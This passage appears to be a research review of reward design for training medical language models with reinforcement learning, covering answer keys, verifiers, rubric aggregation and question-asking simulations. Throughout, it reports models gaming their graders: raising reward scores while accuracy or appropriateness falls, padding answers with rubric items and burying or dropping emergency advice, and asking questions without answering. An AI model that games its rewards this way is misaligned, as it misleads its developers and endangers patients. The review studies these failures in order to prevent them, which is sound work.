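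Gu and colleagues compared their reward with one that scored only correctness and format, starting both times from a model already trained on another model's worked answers. Accuracy on the exam used for training rose from 51.07% to 53.07%. On two other sets of exam questions, it rose from 48.86% to 58.10% and from 12.64% to 16.14%. The responses also cited more facts from the case and ruled out wrong options more often.

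Training also increased the number of unsupported claims. On the training exam, the untrained model averaged 0.69 per answer. Plain GRPO without the worked answers raised accuracy from 41.95% to 50.35% and unsupported claims to 1.21 per answer. The new reward reduced them to 1.06, or to 0.76 with the worked answers, which is still more than before training. The exact figures are uncertain because language models did all the counting and longer responses have room for more claims of every kind. But the pattern was the same on all three tests, so exam scores can rise while explanations include more unsupported claims.

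#### A checker that looks things up

Rules can't determine whether a medical statement is true. In *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model, Med-TIV, to do this by searching research abstracts and textbooks. It reads a question and a chain of reasoning, searches as often as needed, and decides whether the reasoning contains an error. Each round of training used 20,000 labelled examples, half sound and half flawed. The model received a reward when its verdict matched the label and its output followed the required format.

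The answer key here is the correct verdict on the reasoning, and the reward trains the checker, Med-TIV. The model that answers patients' questions stays unchanged and writes up to 32 responses to each question. Med-TIV discards the responses it marks as wrong, and the most common answer among the rest becomes the final answer.

A model with 7 billion parameters answered 60.96% of the exam questions correctly with a single response, 66.38% with simple voting among its responses, and 75.26% with voting after Med-TIV had filtered the responses. The filter helped a stronger model with 32 billion parameters less, raising its accuracy from 75.26% with simple voting to 75.96%.

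Search added less than one percentage point. In a separate comparison, the smaller model reached 69.60% with a checker trained without search and 70.54% with search added. Most of the gain came from training the checker to judge. Search may matter more for rare diseases or recent treatments if the library covers them, but according to the paper, it might not.

A team could use these verdicts to reward the answering model, but the experiment didn't test that. Over thousands of training steps, the answering model could learn the checker's mistakes, which it can't do when the checker only filters finished responses.

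#### Correctness first, then preference

A learned grader can also score reasoning during training, but if its score simply adds to the reward for correctness, a fluent wrong answer may overtake a clumsy right one. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, prevent this by ranking. Their method sorts the answers in a group by correctness. Within the right answers, and again within the wrong ones, it sorts by the score of a process reward model, a grader that rates each step of the reasoning. The advantage then depends only on rank:

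advantage = 2 − (rank − 1) × 4 ÷ (number of answers − 1)

For the pregnant patient whose correct treatment is nitrofurantoin, four answers might come out like this:

| Drug chosen | Correct? | Reasoning score | Rank | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrofurantoin | Yes | 0.90 | 1 | +2 |
| Nitrofurantoin | Yes | 0.40 | 2 | +0.67 |
| Doxycycline | No | 0.95 | 3 | −0.67 |
| Ampicillin | No | 0.70 | 4 | −2 |

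The doxycycline answer has the best reasoning score of all and still ends up below both right answers.

Across four medical tests, G3PO averaged 65.2%, compared with 62.7% for GRPO with rewards for correctness and format alone, and 60.0% for the untrained model. G3PO also scored higher on open-ended questions, with 48.1% against 45.4% for GRPO when a language model graded 2,242 responses against rubrics. A third version, trained on the reasoning score without a check of correctness, scored only 19.1%.

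Pronesti and colleagues also tested what happens when training runs too long, though only on mathematics, by training for three times the usual number of steps. When GRPO used the sum of the two rewards, the average reasoning score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 while accuracy fell from 76.4% to 74.8%, and responses more than doubled in length. The policy still exploited the grader under G3PO's ranking, but less so, with the reasoning score rising from 0.64 to 0.77 and accuracy falling by half a percentage point.

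When every answer in a group is wrong, G3PO still ranks them and gives +2 to the one with the most convincing reasoning, as much as a right answer could get. This is worrying in medicine. A model trained using GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward would learn nothing from such a group. A team using G3PO could avoid the problem by skipping groups with no right answer.

### Medical calculation and patient records

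Exam questions present short, tidy cases. Lin, Wu and Sun (2025), in *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same kind of reward to longer notes and electronic health records (EHRs), using a model with 3 billion parameters. The main lesson from their method, EHRMIND, is that a wrong answer can have two causes, which need different training.

Sometimes the model knows the formula but misapplies it, for example by taking the wrong weight from the notes. It will get some attempts right, and reinforcement learning can strengthen those. In other cases it doesn't know the formula at all. Almost every attempt then fails, and there is nothing to reinforce. For these cases, Lin and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning on about 2,000 worked examples. The table gives accuracy on MedCalc-Bench, the medical calculation test, for some types of question:

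| Type of question | Before training | Reinforcement learning only | Worked examples first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical measurements | 15.8% | 86.3% | 81.3% |
| Laboratory values | 8.9% | 38.8% | 55.7% |
| Severity scores | 8.8% | 7.5% | 18.8% |
| Converting drug doses | 7.5% | 7.5% | 80.0% |
| All seven types | 9.7% | 41.3% | 52.0% |

The difference is clearest in dose conversion. To convert oral cortisone to intravenous prednisolone, the model has to know the drugs' relative strength, which it could learn from the worked examples but not from reinforcement learning alone.

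A test that takes little compute can show which problem a team has before training starts. Lin and colleagues let the untrained model try each training question 12 times and counted the questions it got right at least once. For dose conversion, this was only 3.4% of questions. Across the seven types, this measure explained 91% of the variation in how much reinforcement learning alone improved accuracy. The test needs adjusting for tasks with only a few possible answers, because 12 random guesses at a yes-or-no question will almost always include the right one. For those tasks, the researchers counted a question only if the model got it right consistently.

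Worked examples help a model only with the formulas they contain. Some of the laboratory, risk and severity questions in the test needed formulas that never appeared in training, and the trained model did worse than OpenAI's o3-mini on the unseen risk and severity formulas.

*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) tabulates published results on this test, and the top two scores, 73.95% and 71.4%, come from models trained with reinforcement learning. The second model was graded against recalculated answers rather than the original key. Lin and colleagues also required an exact match, without the test's usual margin for equations. Because grading differs in these ways, small differences between such scores mean little.

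#### When one category disappears

Lin and colleagues next asked the model to classify patients as "eligible", "excluded" or "irrelevant" for a clinical trial. Reinforcement learning alone raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the three categories, from 26.4% to 55.4%. But the model practically lost the ability to identify "irrelevant" cases. Its F1 score for that category, which combines the share of such cases it finds with how often it is right when it gives that answer, fell from 29.3% to 0.5%. Starting with worked examples raised this score to 34.6% and balanced accuracy to 63.1%.

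The advance test had predicted trouble here, since the untrained model was reliably right on only 3% of "irrelevant" cases. But the test was a poor guide for "eligible" cases. The untrained model was reliably right on none of them, yet reinforcement learning alone raised the F1 score from 4.1% to 63.8%.

In a further task, the model read a patient's history and predicted whether one of four conditions, such as a heart attack or pancreatic cancer, would follow within a set time. Reinforcement learning improved balanced accuracy for all four, but the written reasoning became much shorter, and the model often gave only a prediction. A yes-or-no key gives the same reward whether or not the model explains its answer. Worked examples kept the reasoning longer, and GPT-4o, acting as grader, preferred the longer reasoning.

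Lin and colleagues' own results make it hard to accept their claim that rule-based rewards are immune to reward hacking. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that the model may have relied on shallow rules to predict heart attacks. Flattering or persuasive wording doesn't affect a program that compares answers with a key, but a policy can still satisfy the program without doing the work the developers wanted.

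### When the key is wrong

All these methods assume that the key is right. Take the confused 70-year-old with pneumonia, whose correct CURB-65 score is 3. Suppose whoever prepared the key overlooked the confusion and recorded 2. The policy writes four answers:

| Answer | Score given | Medically correct? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Yes | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 3 | Yes | 0 | −0.58 |
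| 3 | 3 | Yes | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 2 | No | 1 | +1.73 |

The update makes the policy more likely to overlook confusion, a danger sign in patients with pneumonia. When the policy is better, an answer that repeats the key's mistake gets an even larger advantage. If 15 of 16 answers are correct and one repeats the mistake, its advantage is about +3.87. If no answer repeats the mistake, every reward is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the question. A wrong key therefore does the most harm when the policy sometimes makes the same error, such as overlooking a line in the notes.

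A mistake in a formula does more damage than an isolated mistake, because training will reward the same wrong method on every question that uses the formula.

G3PO is especially vulnerable to wrong keys. In the CURB-65 example, it would give the wrong answer +2 however good the reasoning in the other three answers, because it always puts matching the key ahead of reasoning. Pronesti and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that a weighted sum would let the reasoning score offset some of the key's errors.

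An audit by Ye and colleagues estimated that at least 27% of the answers in MedCalc-Bench were faulty. The benchmark's developers had used a language model to help derive some of them. When physicians worked through 50 of the cases themselves, their answers agreed with the original key on 20% and with the audit's recalculated key on 74%. These 50 cases probably included an unusual number of doubtful ones, since 20% agreement is much lower than an error rate of 27% would suggest.

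The audit team then used reinforcement learning to train one model on the original answers and another on the recalculated ones, and tested both on cases that physicians had labelled. The model trained on the recalculated key scored 13.5 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 10.6 to 16.6) and also did better on related medical tasks. This gain was far larger than those from most of the reward designs above. Since the recalculated key still differed from physicians' answers on about a quarter of the 50 cases, a better key might increase the gain further.

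Wrong keys also distort test results. Ye and colleagues found that the original answers made leading models look 16 to 23 percentage points less accurate than they were. The EHRMIND results date from before the audit, so the 52% in the table above may be an underestimate, though it could also include credit for reproducing the key's mistakes.

Having physicians check every answer is expensive, so developers look for the suspicious ones. For Fleming-R1, Liu and colleagues gave each question to a strong language model five times. If none of its answers matched the key, a person reviewed the key. This catches many errors, but it misses those that the model shares with the key, which are a particular risk when a language model helped write the key.

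The way a team selects questions also affects how many wrong keys end up in training. A model that usually gets medical questions right will rarely match a wrong key, so a question with a wrong key will look almost unsolvable. InfiMed2 favors questions of medium difficulty, which filters out some wrong keys but also removes hard questions with correct keys. Fleming-R1 does the opposite in its second stage of training, using two questions that the model keeps failing for every one it gets right. Any wrong keys that survived the first review will be concentrated among the failed questions, so a physician should check those questions again before the team gives them extra weight.

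## Rewards built from rubrics

Most advice to patients has no answer key, so developers often grade it with a rubric. GRPO needs one number per answer, so developers also have to choose a rule for combining the grader's verdicts on the separate criteria. This aggregation rule usually gets less attention than the criteria, but a poor one can teach a model to leave out or bury the most important advice.

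### Writing the criteria

Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria separately for each conversation, which takes a lot of expert time. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead gave GPT-4o each medical question with a reference answer and asked for a list of criteria clear enough for a non-expert to check. The model labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a common mistake. This produced rubrics for about 20,000 questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria each.

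One question concerns a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood. How much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours? The reference answer calculates 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a measure of the amount of a dissolved substance) for a full correction. It then recommends starting with about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The model turned this into seven criteria, and Gunjal and colleagues gave each category a fixed weight:

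| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | Important | 0.7 |
| Explains what the base deficit means | Optional | 0.3 |
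| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | Pitfall, reworded as something to do | 0.9 |

A rubric like this inherits any mistake in the reference answer. If 150 mEq were the wrong dose, recommending it would still be an essential criterion.

Gunjal and colleagues compared sources of rubrics by training models on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and testing them on 1,000 others. The model trained with physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. Training with rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers worked about as well (35.9%), but the score was 32.0% when the language model wrote the rubrics without those answers. Expert knowledge therefore still matters, though it can come from a reference answer instead of a handwritten rubric.

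### Marking each criterion or the whole list

The usual way to combine the verdicts is a normalised weighted sum:

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. The weights in the bicarbonate rubric add up to 5.3. An answer that recommends a dose of 400 mEq instead of 150 but meets every other criterion earns (5.3 − 1.0) ÷ 5.3, or 0.81. HealthBench's formula is nearly the same but handles negative criteria differently.

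In implicit aggregation, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one mark from 1 to 10, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1. The grader can therefore give a low mark to an otherwise good answer that contains a wrong dose, but nobody can see exactly how it reached the mark.

Gunjal and colleagues tested both methods by training a model with 7 billion parameters for 300 steps, with 16 answers to each question. Implicit aggregation did best overall. The model trained with it scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on marks from a grader with no rubric. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being correct and concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

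Much of the gain may come from giving the grader better information. In the comparison on HealthBench conversations, the model scored 23.9% when trained with a grader that had no rubric. Letting the grader see a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and converting that answer into a rubric raised it to 35.9%. Rubrics also helped weak graders more than strong ones. They raised the trained model's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with a small 7-billion-parameter grader, and from 25.3% to 27.9% with GPT-4o mini.

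Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfall criteria left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models are bad at predicting which mistakes another model will make. In the main tests, GPT-4o mini graded the answers during both training and testing, so some of the improvement could come from learning to write answers that this grader scores highly.

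### How small tips can outweigh an ambulance

A weighted sum lets a model make up for missing one criterion by meeting others. Suppose a man writes that his father has had crushing chest pain for twenty minutes. The rubric gives 5 points for "call an ambulance now" and 2 points each for five minor tips: have him sit down, loosen his clothing, note when the pain began, collect his medicines and unlock the front door. The maximum is 15. The policy writes four answers:

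| Answer | Points | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ambulance only | 5 | 0.33 | −1.21 |
| 2. All five tips, no ambulance | 10 | 0.67 | +1.21 |
| 3. Ambulance and two tips | 9 | 0.60 | +0.73 |
| 4. Three tips, no ambulance | 6 | 0.40 | −0.73 |

The ambulance has the largest weight in the rubric, but the update pushes the policy most strongly towards an answer that omits it. The update pushes the policy most strongly away from the answer that mentions only the ambulance, which is the one thing the father needs.

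Giving the ambulance criterion 11 points would fix this example, because the five tips together are worth only 10. But a rubric with 30 criteria would need a much larger weight, and somebody would have to identify the critical criterion in every rubric. The tips are also easier to learn, because a model can add "note when the pain began" to almost any answer but has to understand the case to recognise an emergency.

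Now suppose an answer earns 15 points for meeting all six criteria and 0 otherwise. Answer 2 falls from 10 points to 0, because tips can no longer make up for the missing ambulance. But the other three answers also get 0, so the policy learns nothing until it happens to write an answer that meets every criterion. The rule also penalizes leaving out the advice to unlock the door as heavily as leaving out the ambulance. A practical version therefore needs several smaller groups of criteria.

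### Higher scores, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether models trained on weighted sums learn to collect easy points. The researchers used GRPO to train the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on medical questions with around 30 criteria each. They ran the training three times, for 300 steps, and measured two things on HealthBench.

Rubric coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, which are the same kind used in training. Published work usually reports this score. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which the team held out of training. These criteria check whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

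Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with appropriateness falling from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the training and tested the 4-billion-parameter model every 50 steps, most of the fall in appropriateness had happened by the first test.

The answers grew from roughly 3,000 characters to 11,700. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that conversation. One criterion was to avoid a wordy or unclear emergency referral that could distract the user from seeking care. In another case, the user needed to call 911, but the trained model did not mention this until 2,165 characters into its reply.

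Language models did all of this scoring, and no clinician graded the trained models' answers. On HealthBench's set of human judgements, the main test grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65). The fall in appropriateness is large enough to take seriously, but it doesn't measure harm to patients.

#### Length, grader and training penalty

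The researchers tested several other explanations while keeping the weighted sum:

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| More weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Strong KL penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |

Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness. This is good evidence that shortening long answers doesn't fix them. It doesn't completely rule out length as a cause, because the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

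The researchers tripled the weights of criteria tagged as critical, removed the points for formatting and duplicates, and penalised needless tests. Appropriateness stayed about the same, so these modest changes to the weights weren't enough.

A strong KL penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness but removed about two-thirds of the gain in coverage, so the model had mostly stopped learning. Weaker penalties also reduced the gain in coverage and left appropriateness between 25.8 and 27.9.

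A change of grader doesn't explain the result either, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored both the measure that rose and the one that fell. Scores from GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, were lower overall but also showed a large fall in appropriateness, from 33.7 to 14.4. Scores from a grader in the same family as the training grader showed a smaller fall, from 78.0 to 69.8. A team that tests its model with such a grader could therefore miss much of the damage.

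The researchers also asked two models to judge pairs of answers without the rubrics and without knowing which model had written each answer. Among the pairs where each judge reached a consistent decision, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 66% and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 94%.

Supervised fine-tuning gave the most surprising result. When the researchers trained the same starting model to imitate the answers supplied with the rubric dataset, its appropriateness rose to 66.3, so the material itself was not the problem. This much simpler method also raised the HealthBench score as much as the best reinforcement learning method in the study did. However, the model's accuracy on medical exam questions fell by 5.7 points, and a team would have to decide whether that loss is acceptable.

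#### Testing the incentive before training

A team can check for this problem before training. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them in specific ways and measured how each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning raised the reward by about 1 point, so changes of that size are mostly noise.

Under the weighted sum, naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the score by an average of 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered the score by only 0.9 points, and recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower it at all. Judging by these averages, an answer would score higher if it lost its key advice but mentioned one more rubric item. This check with edited answers predicted what training later did, and it requires only a few hundred such answers and a grader.

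### Grouping criteria that belong together

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, each covering one part of the task. A language model does the sorting once, before training. A group counts only if the answer meets all its criteria and doesn't trigger its failure clause, a sentence describing something that spoils that part of the answer whatever else it contains. The reward is:

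reward = total weight of the groups passed ÷ total weight of all groups

The weight of a group is the sum of the weights of its criteria, ignoring minus signs. A negative criterion becomes a condition that the answer must not break.

Grouping criteria changes which improvements raise the reward most. In the ambulance example, suppose all six criteria form one group, and the policy mentions the ambulance in 10% of answers and each tip in 90%. If the criteria are independent, learning to mention the ambulance every time would raise the average reward from 0.9 to 8.9 points out of 15, while learning to include one of the tips every time would add only about 0.1. Under a weighted sum, the same improvements would add 4.5 and 0.2 points, so grouping makes the missing critical step more valuable relative to the tips.

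In one training case, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric had 32 criteria, which ProRubric combined into four groups:

| Group | Weight | Examples of what makes it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 59 | Doesn't recommend urgent evaluation |
| Possible causes | 118 | Mentions only harmless causes |
| Expected tests | 36 | Leaves out a scan of both painful areas |
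| Clear communication | 20 | Uses medical terms without explaining them |

Within a group, a good explanation of whiplash can no longer make up for a missing warning about internal bleeding. But the groups' points are still added together, so success in other groups can partly offset failure in one. An answer that passes everything except the emergency group earns 174 of 233 points, or 0.75. In this rubric, the list of possible causes carries twice as many points as recognising the emergency.

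The researchers compared several versions, again with Qwen3-4B:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Original criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall mark for the original criteria | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
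| ProRubric with only one group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

ProRubric did better than the weighted sum on both measures. But its appropriateness of 36.8 was still far below the untrained model's 54.1, so training made the model worse by the physicians' criteria. The two graders that compared answers without a rubric disagreed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually chose ProRubric's answers over the untrained model's, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80% of the pairs it decided.

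Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the appropriateness lost under the weighted sum. This is the strongest evidence that aggregation caused part of the problem. Length alone can't explain the loss, because the version with partial credit scored 10 points higher on appropriateness than the weighted sum even though its answers were almost as long, at about 11,500 characters.

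Partial credit worked as well as all-or-nothing groups, so the results don't show that such groups are necessary. The single overall mark that Gunjal and colleagues had tested a year earlier also worked as well, and it is much easier to set up. With only one group, all the answers in about two-thirds of the sets received the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from those sets, as in the ambulance example.

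The failure clauses added about 2 points of appropriateness. In the test on edited answers, ProRubric reduced the reward for naming an item from 7.3 points to 2.2, and a needless test lowered the reward by 5.8 points. But deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 2.2 points. Extra material still raised the reward, and ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters.

Another criterion required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Adding it raised appropriateness to 34.2 with the weighted sum and 43.1 with ProRubric, while coverage stayed about the same or improved. However, this criterion is close to what the held-out criteria measure, so part of the gain may come from training towards the test. The training grader also often marked it as unmet without good reason.

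The damage from weighted sums varies by task. On a different measure that the researchers applied across subjects, appropriateness fell most in medicine, fell less in science and general conversation, and rose in writing. Naming a term earned almost no points in science, but answers there still lost focus because the policy could gain points by adding correct but unrequested material.

### Alternating between kinds of criteria

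Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, sort HealthBench's criteria into accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. Instead of adding up the whole rubric, they base the reward on only one of these classes during each pass through the training data, then switch to another for the next pass.

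Suppose the ambulance counts as accuracy and the five tips count as completeness. While the policy trains on accuracy, an answer with only the ambulance earns 1 and an answer with only the tips earns 0. When training moves to completeness, the rewards reverse. The method therefore depends on the policy retaining what it learnt in earlier passes, and the order of the classes affected the results.

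On 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training, alternating did slightly better than the weighted sum at every model size:

| Model size | Weighted sum | Alternating |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| 4 billion | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| 8 billion | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| 14 billion | 0.762 | 0.788 |

The researchers averaged these results over five runs. They also tried choosing the next class by training briefly on each one and picking the most successful. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this raised the score from 0.712 to 0.746 and increased training time by about 30%.

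Lan and colleagues attribute the improvement to higher variance in the scores. Averaging several classes hides differences between answers, because an accurate but incomplete answer can get the same score as a complete but inaccurate one. They measured a variance among 16 answers to a question of 0.10 for the weighted sum and between 0.16 and 0.20 for the separate classes. But this can't be the full explanation, because standard GRPO removes the size of the differences between rewards.

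It isn't clear whether the alternating method prevents the loss of appropriateness. The criteria within each class still form a weighted sum, and the test used the same kind of rubric as training. Both the weighted sum and the alternating method could have raised coverage while making the main advice harder to find.

### Partial credit for heart questions

Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, keep the weighted sum but change how it becomes a reward. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the heart-related questions from the dataset that Gunjal and colleagues had released. One of their rewards works in two steps:

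score = share of positive points earned − 0.5 × share of negative points incurred

reward = 20 × score^1.2 × (1 + 0.2 × log(1 + number of criteria) ÷ log 26)

Negative scores count as 0. The power of 1.2 slightly favours very good answers. The last part gives a bonus for long rubrics, on the reasoning that meeting 17 of 18 criteria is harder than meeting 5 of 5. A second reward, called the hybrid, has no bonus for rubric length and gives up to 15 points for partial success, plus 5 more for a perfect answer.

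The researchers tested the models on 500 heart-related HealthBench examples:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 36.2% |
| Weighted sum | 39.6% |
| One overall mark | 41.2% |
| Hybrid reward | 49.8% |
| Reward with bonus for long rubrics | 50.2% |

These are large gains, but the explanation is doubtful. All the answers to a question share one rubric, so the bonus multiplies all their rewards by the same number. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which cancels it out. The bonus should therefore have almost no effect on training, and the hybrid did just as well without it. An ordinary weighted sum also gives partial credit, so partial credit alone can't explain the difference. The difference may come from the penalties, the emphasis on very good answers or chance variation between training runs. The same model graded the answers in training and testing.

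The formula doesn't stop compensation either. In the ambulance example, an answer with only the five tips would earn about 13.8 and one with only the ambulance about 6.0. The first earns 2.3 times as much as the second, compared with twice as much under the plain weighted sum.

Unlike the other studies of aggregation, this one had a clinician, who is also a co-author, review the trained model's answers. The clinician read 56 answers from the model trained with the bonus and found 34 acceptable. Eight could have caused serious or life-threatening harm if someone had acted on them without further medical advice. The most common problem, found in nine answers, was failing to ask for missing information. Five answers missed an emergency referral, four gave false reassurance, and only one contained an incorrect fact.

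The clinician didn't review answers from the untrained model, so we can't tell whether training made these problems more or less common. Still, the review shows why average scores are not enough. Ahmadi and colleagues report in their summary that fewer than 2% of responses were unsafe, because the clinician labelled only one that way, but 14% were in the two worst categories of the separate rating for severity of harm.

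### How a developer specifies the reward

In practice, a developer can set up such a reward with a short prompt and a formula. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide gives an example about company security. One grader checks whether a yes-or-no style verdict is correct, and another scores the explanation from 0 to 1. The developer combines them with this line:

`0.5 * compliant + 0.5 * explanation`

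This is a weighted sum, so a wrong verdict with a perfect explanation earns 0.5. Multiplying the two scores instead would give that answer 0. For the chest pain question, a developer could write:

`ambulance * (0.4 + 0.6 * tips)`

Here `ambulance` is 1 or 0, and `tips` is the share of the tips included. The tips alone now earn 0, the ambulance alone earns 0.4, and a complete answer earns 1. Unlike the rule that all six criteria must hold, this formula still distinguishes between incomplete answers. None of the studies above tested it, and it wouldn't stop a model from mentioning the ambulance only in the tenth paragraph.

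The guide advises developers to use the method only when independent experts agree on the right answer and the model already succeeds some of the time. However, OpenAI is closing the service. According to its *Deprecations* page, new customers lost access in May 2026 and existing customers can't start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. The only model the service supported for reinforcement learning, o4-mini, had a shutdown date of 23 October 2026. Other companies offer similar services. For example, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning* announcement (2026) describes one for models with publicly available weights.

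An earlier tutorial from OpenAI (2025) shows how a grader can return one mark for a whole rubric. The developer writes the rubric in ordinary English inside the grader's prompt. Under this rubric, a good reply should seek missing information, prioritise the most useful questions and be concise. The prompt also includes one example worth 1.0 and another worth 0.0, with an instruction to return only a number. The tutorial uses o4-mini as both the policy and the grader, with just 12 training questions about minor matters such as exercise.

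After training, OpenAI asked the model how many sets per muscle a beginner should do each week. The original model had recommended 6 to 10, but the trained model asked six questions and gave no number. The rubric rewarded this response because none of its criteria required an answer.

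## Rewards for models that ask questions before deciding

Asking questions is the right response to many medical messages, although OpenAI's tutorial model learnt to ask too many. A patient may write only that her lips are swollen and not mention the tablet that caused the swelling. A model that talks to patients has to choose what to ask, stop when it has enough information and then decide.

The decision alone doesn't show how well the model asked questions. Suppose a model sends a man with chest pain to hospital after asking only his age. If he is having a heart attack, the decision is right, and a reward based only on the decision gives full marks. But the model might have sent him there even if he had only pulled a muscle, because it asked nothing that would distinguish the two.

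### Three tasks with a known best policy

Murphy and Saenz built three simulated tasks to study this problem. In the first, the model decides whether to renew a prescription for a blood-pressure drug or an anti-inflammatory painkiller. In the second, it assesses a patient with chest or abdominal pain. In the third, it chooses a dose of blood thinner, weighing the risk of a clot against the risk of bleeding.

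Each case has a hidden state, such as how dangerous the condition is, and between 6 and 18 findings that are either present or absent. The model can ask about one finding at a time or commit to a decision, which ends the case. The reward is:

reward = value of the decision − 0.03 × number of questions

A table that the researchers wrote by hand gives each decision a value for each hidden state. Each question subtracts 0.03 from the reward, so a decision worth 0.90 after three questions earns 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81. A fourth question is worth asking only if it is expected to raise the decision's value by more than 0.03.

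Because the researchers set every probability in the simulator, they could calculate the best policy exactly. That policy is to weigh how each possible answer would change the decision, and to stop when no remaining question would help enough to justify asking it. For one patient with chest pain, this means asking about a blood marker of heart damage, the heart tracing, breathlessness and blood pressure, then starting emergency treatment. Real medicine has no such exact standard, which is the main reason to study the problem in a simulator.

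### How a guess can beat a careful assessment

One of the test patients has abdominal pain and needs emergency treatment. The best policy asks four questions and earns 0.83, so the right decision must be worth 0.95. A model that asks one question and admits the patient to hospital earns 0.17. Suppose the policy produces these four dialogues, and GRPO compares them:

| Dialogue | Questions | Decision | Reward | Advantage |
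|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lucky guess | 1 | Emergency treatment | 0.92 | +0.90 |
| 2. Four useful questions | 4 | Emergency treatment | 0.83 | +0.59 |
| 3. Four useful and four useless questions | 8 | Emergency treatment | 0.71 | +0.18 |
| 4. Too little evidence | 1 | Admission | 0.17 | −1.67 |

The update favours the lucky guess over the careful assessment. It also reinforces the useless questions in dialogue 3 as strongly as the useful ones, because every token in a dialogue gets the same advantage.

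The policy may not settle on guessing "emergency", because that guess loses reward on the many patients who don't need emergency care, but it can settle on a middle option. After training with only a reward for the decision and a penalty for questions, the model most often asked this patient one question and then admitted them, which it did in six of 12 dialogues.

Murphy and Saenz therefore checked the dialogues for a list of procedural failures:

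| Failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Blind commitment | The model decides without asking for any relevant finding |
| One-question collapse | It keeps deciding after a single question, even when cases need more |
| Premature commitment | It decides before it has the findings that would support the decision |
| Unsupported escalation | It chooses an emergency action without the evidence for one |
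| Hedging | It overuses a middle option that does reasonably well on common cases |
| Over-gathering | It asks far more than the best policy would, especially about low-risk patients |
| High-risk regression | Results on high-risk cases get worse, even if the average improves |

These failures overlap. A model that admits the patient with abdominal pain after one question has both committed prematurely and hedged. Average reward doesn't show either failure, so someone has to read the dialogues.

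### Two checks before training

A team can find out cheaply whether reinforcement learning has any chance of helping. One check is whether asking questions is useful at all. It compares the best policy with the best fixed decision, meaning the single action that does best when the model gives it to everyone without asking anything:

gap = average value of the best policy − average value of the best fixed decision

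If the gap is close to zero, even perfect questioning would barely help. The gap was 0.161 in the diagnostic task but only 0.075 in the dosing task.

The other check, similar to the advance test in the EHRMIND work, is whether the model can already produce a good dialogue. The researchers sampled 12 dialogues per case and counted the cases where at least one dialogue came within 0.03 of the best policy's reward. The untrained model met this standard in 35% of the diagnostic cases. If the figure is zero, the model needs more worked examples first.

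This second figure does not measure reliability, because a model that handles a case well only once in 20 tries still has a 46% chance of at least one success in 12. Training on the diagnostic task went wrong even though the task passed both checks.

### Credit for informative questions

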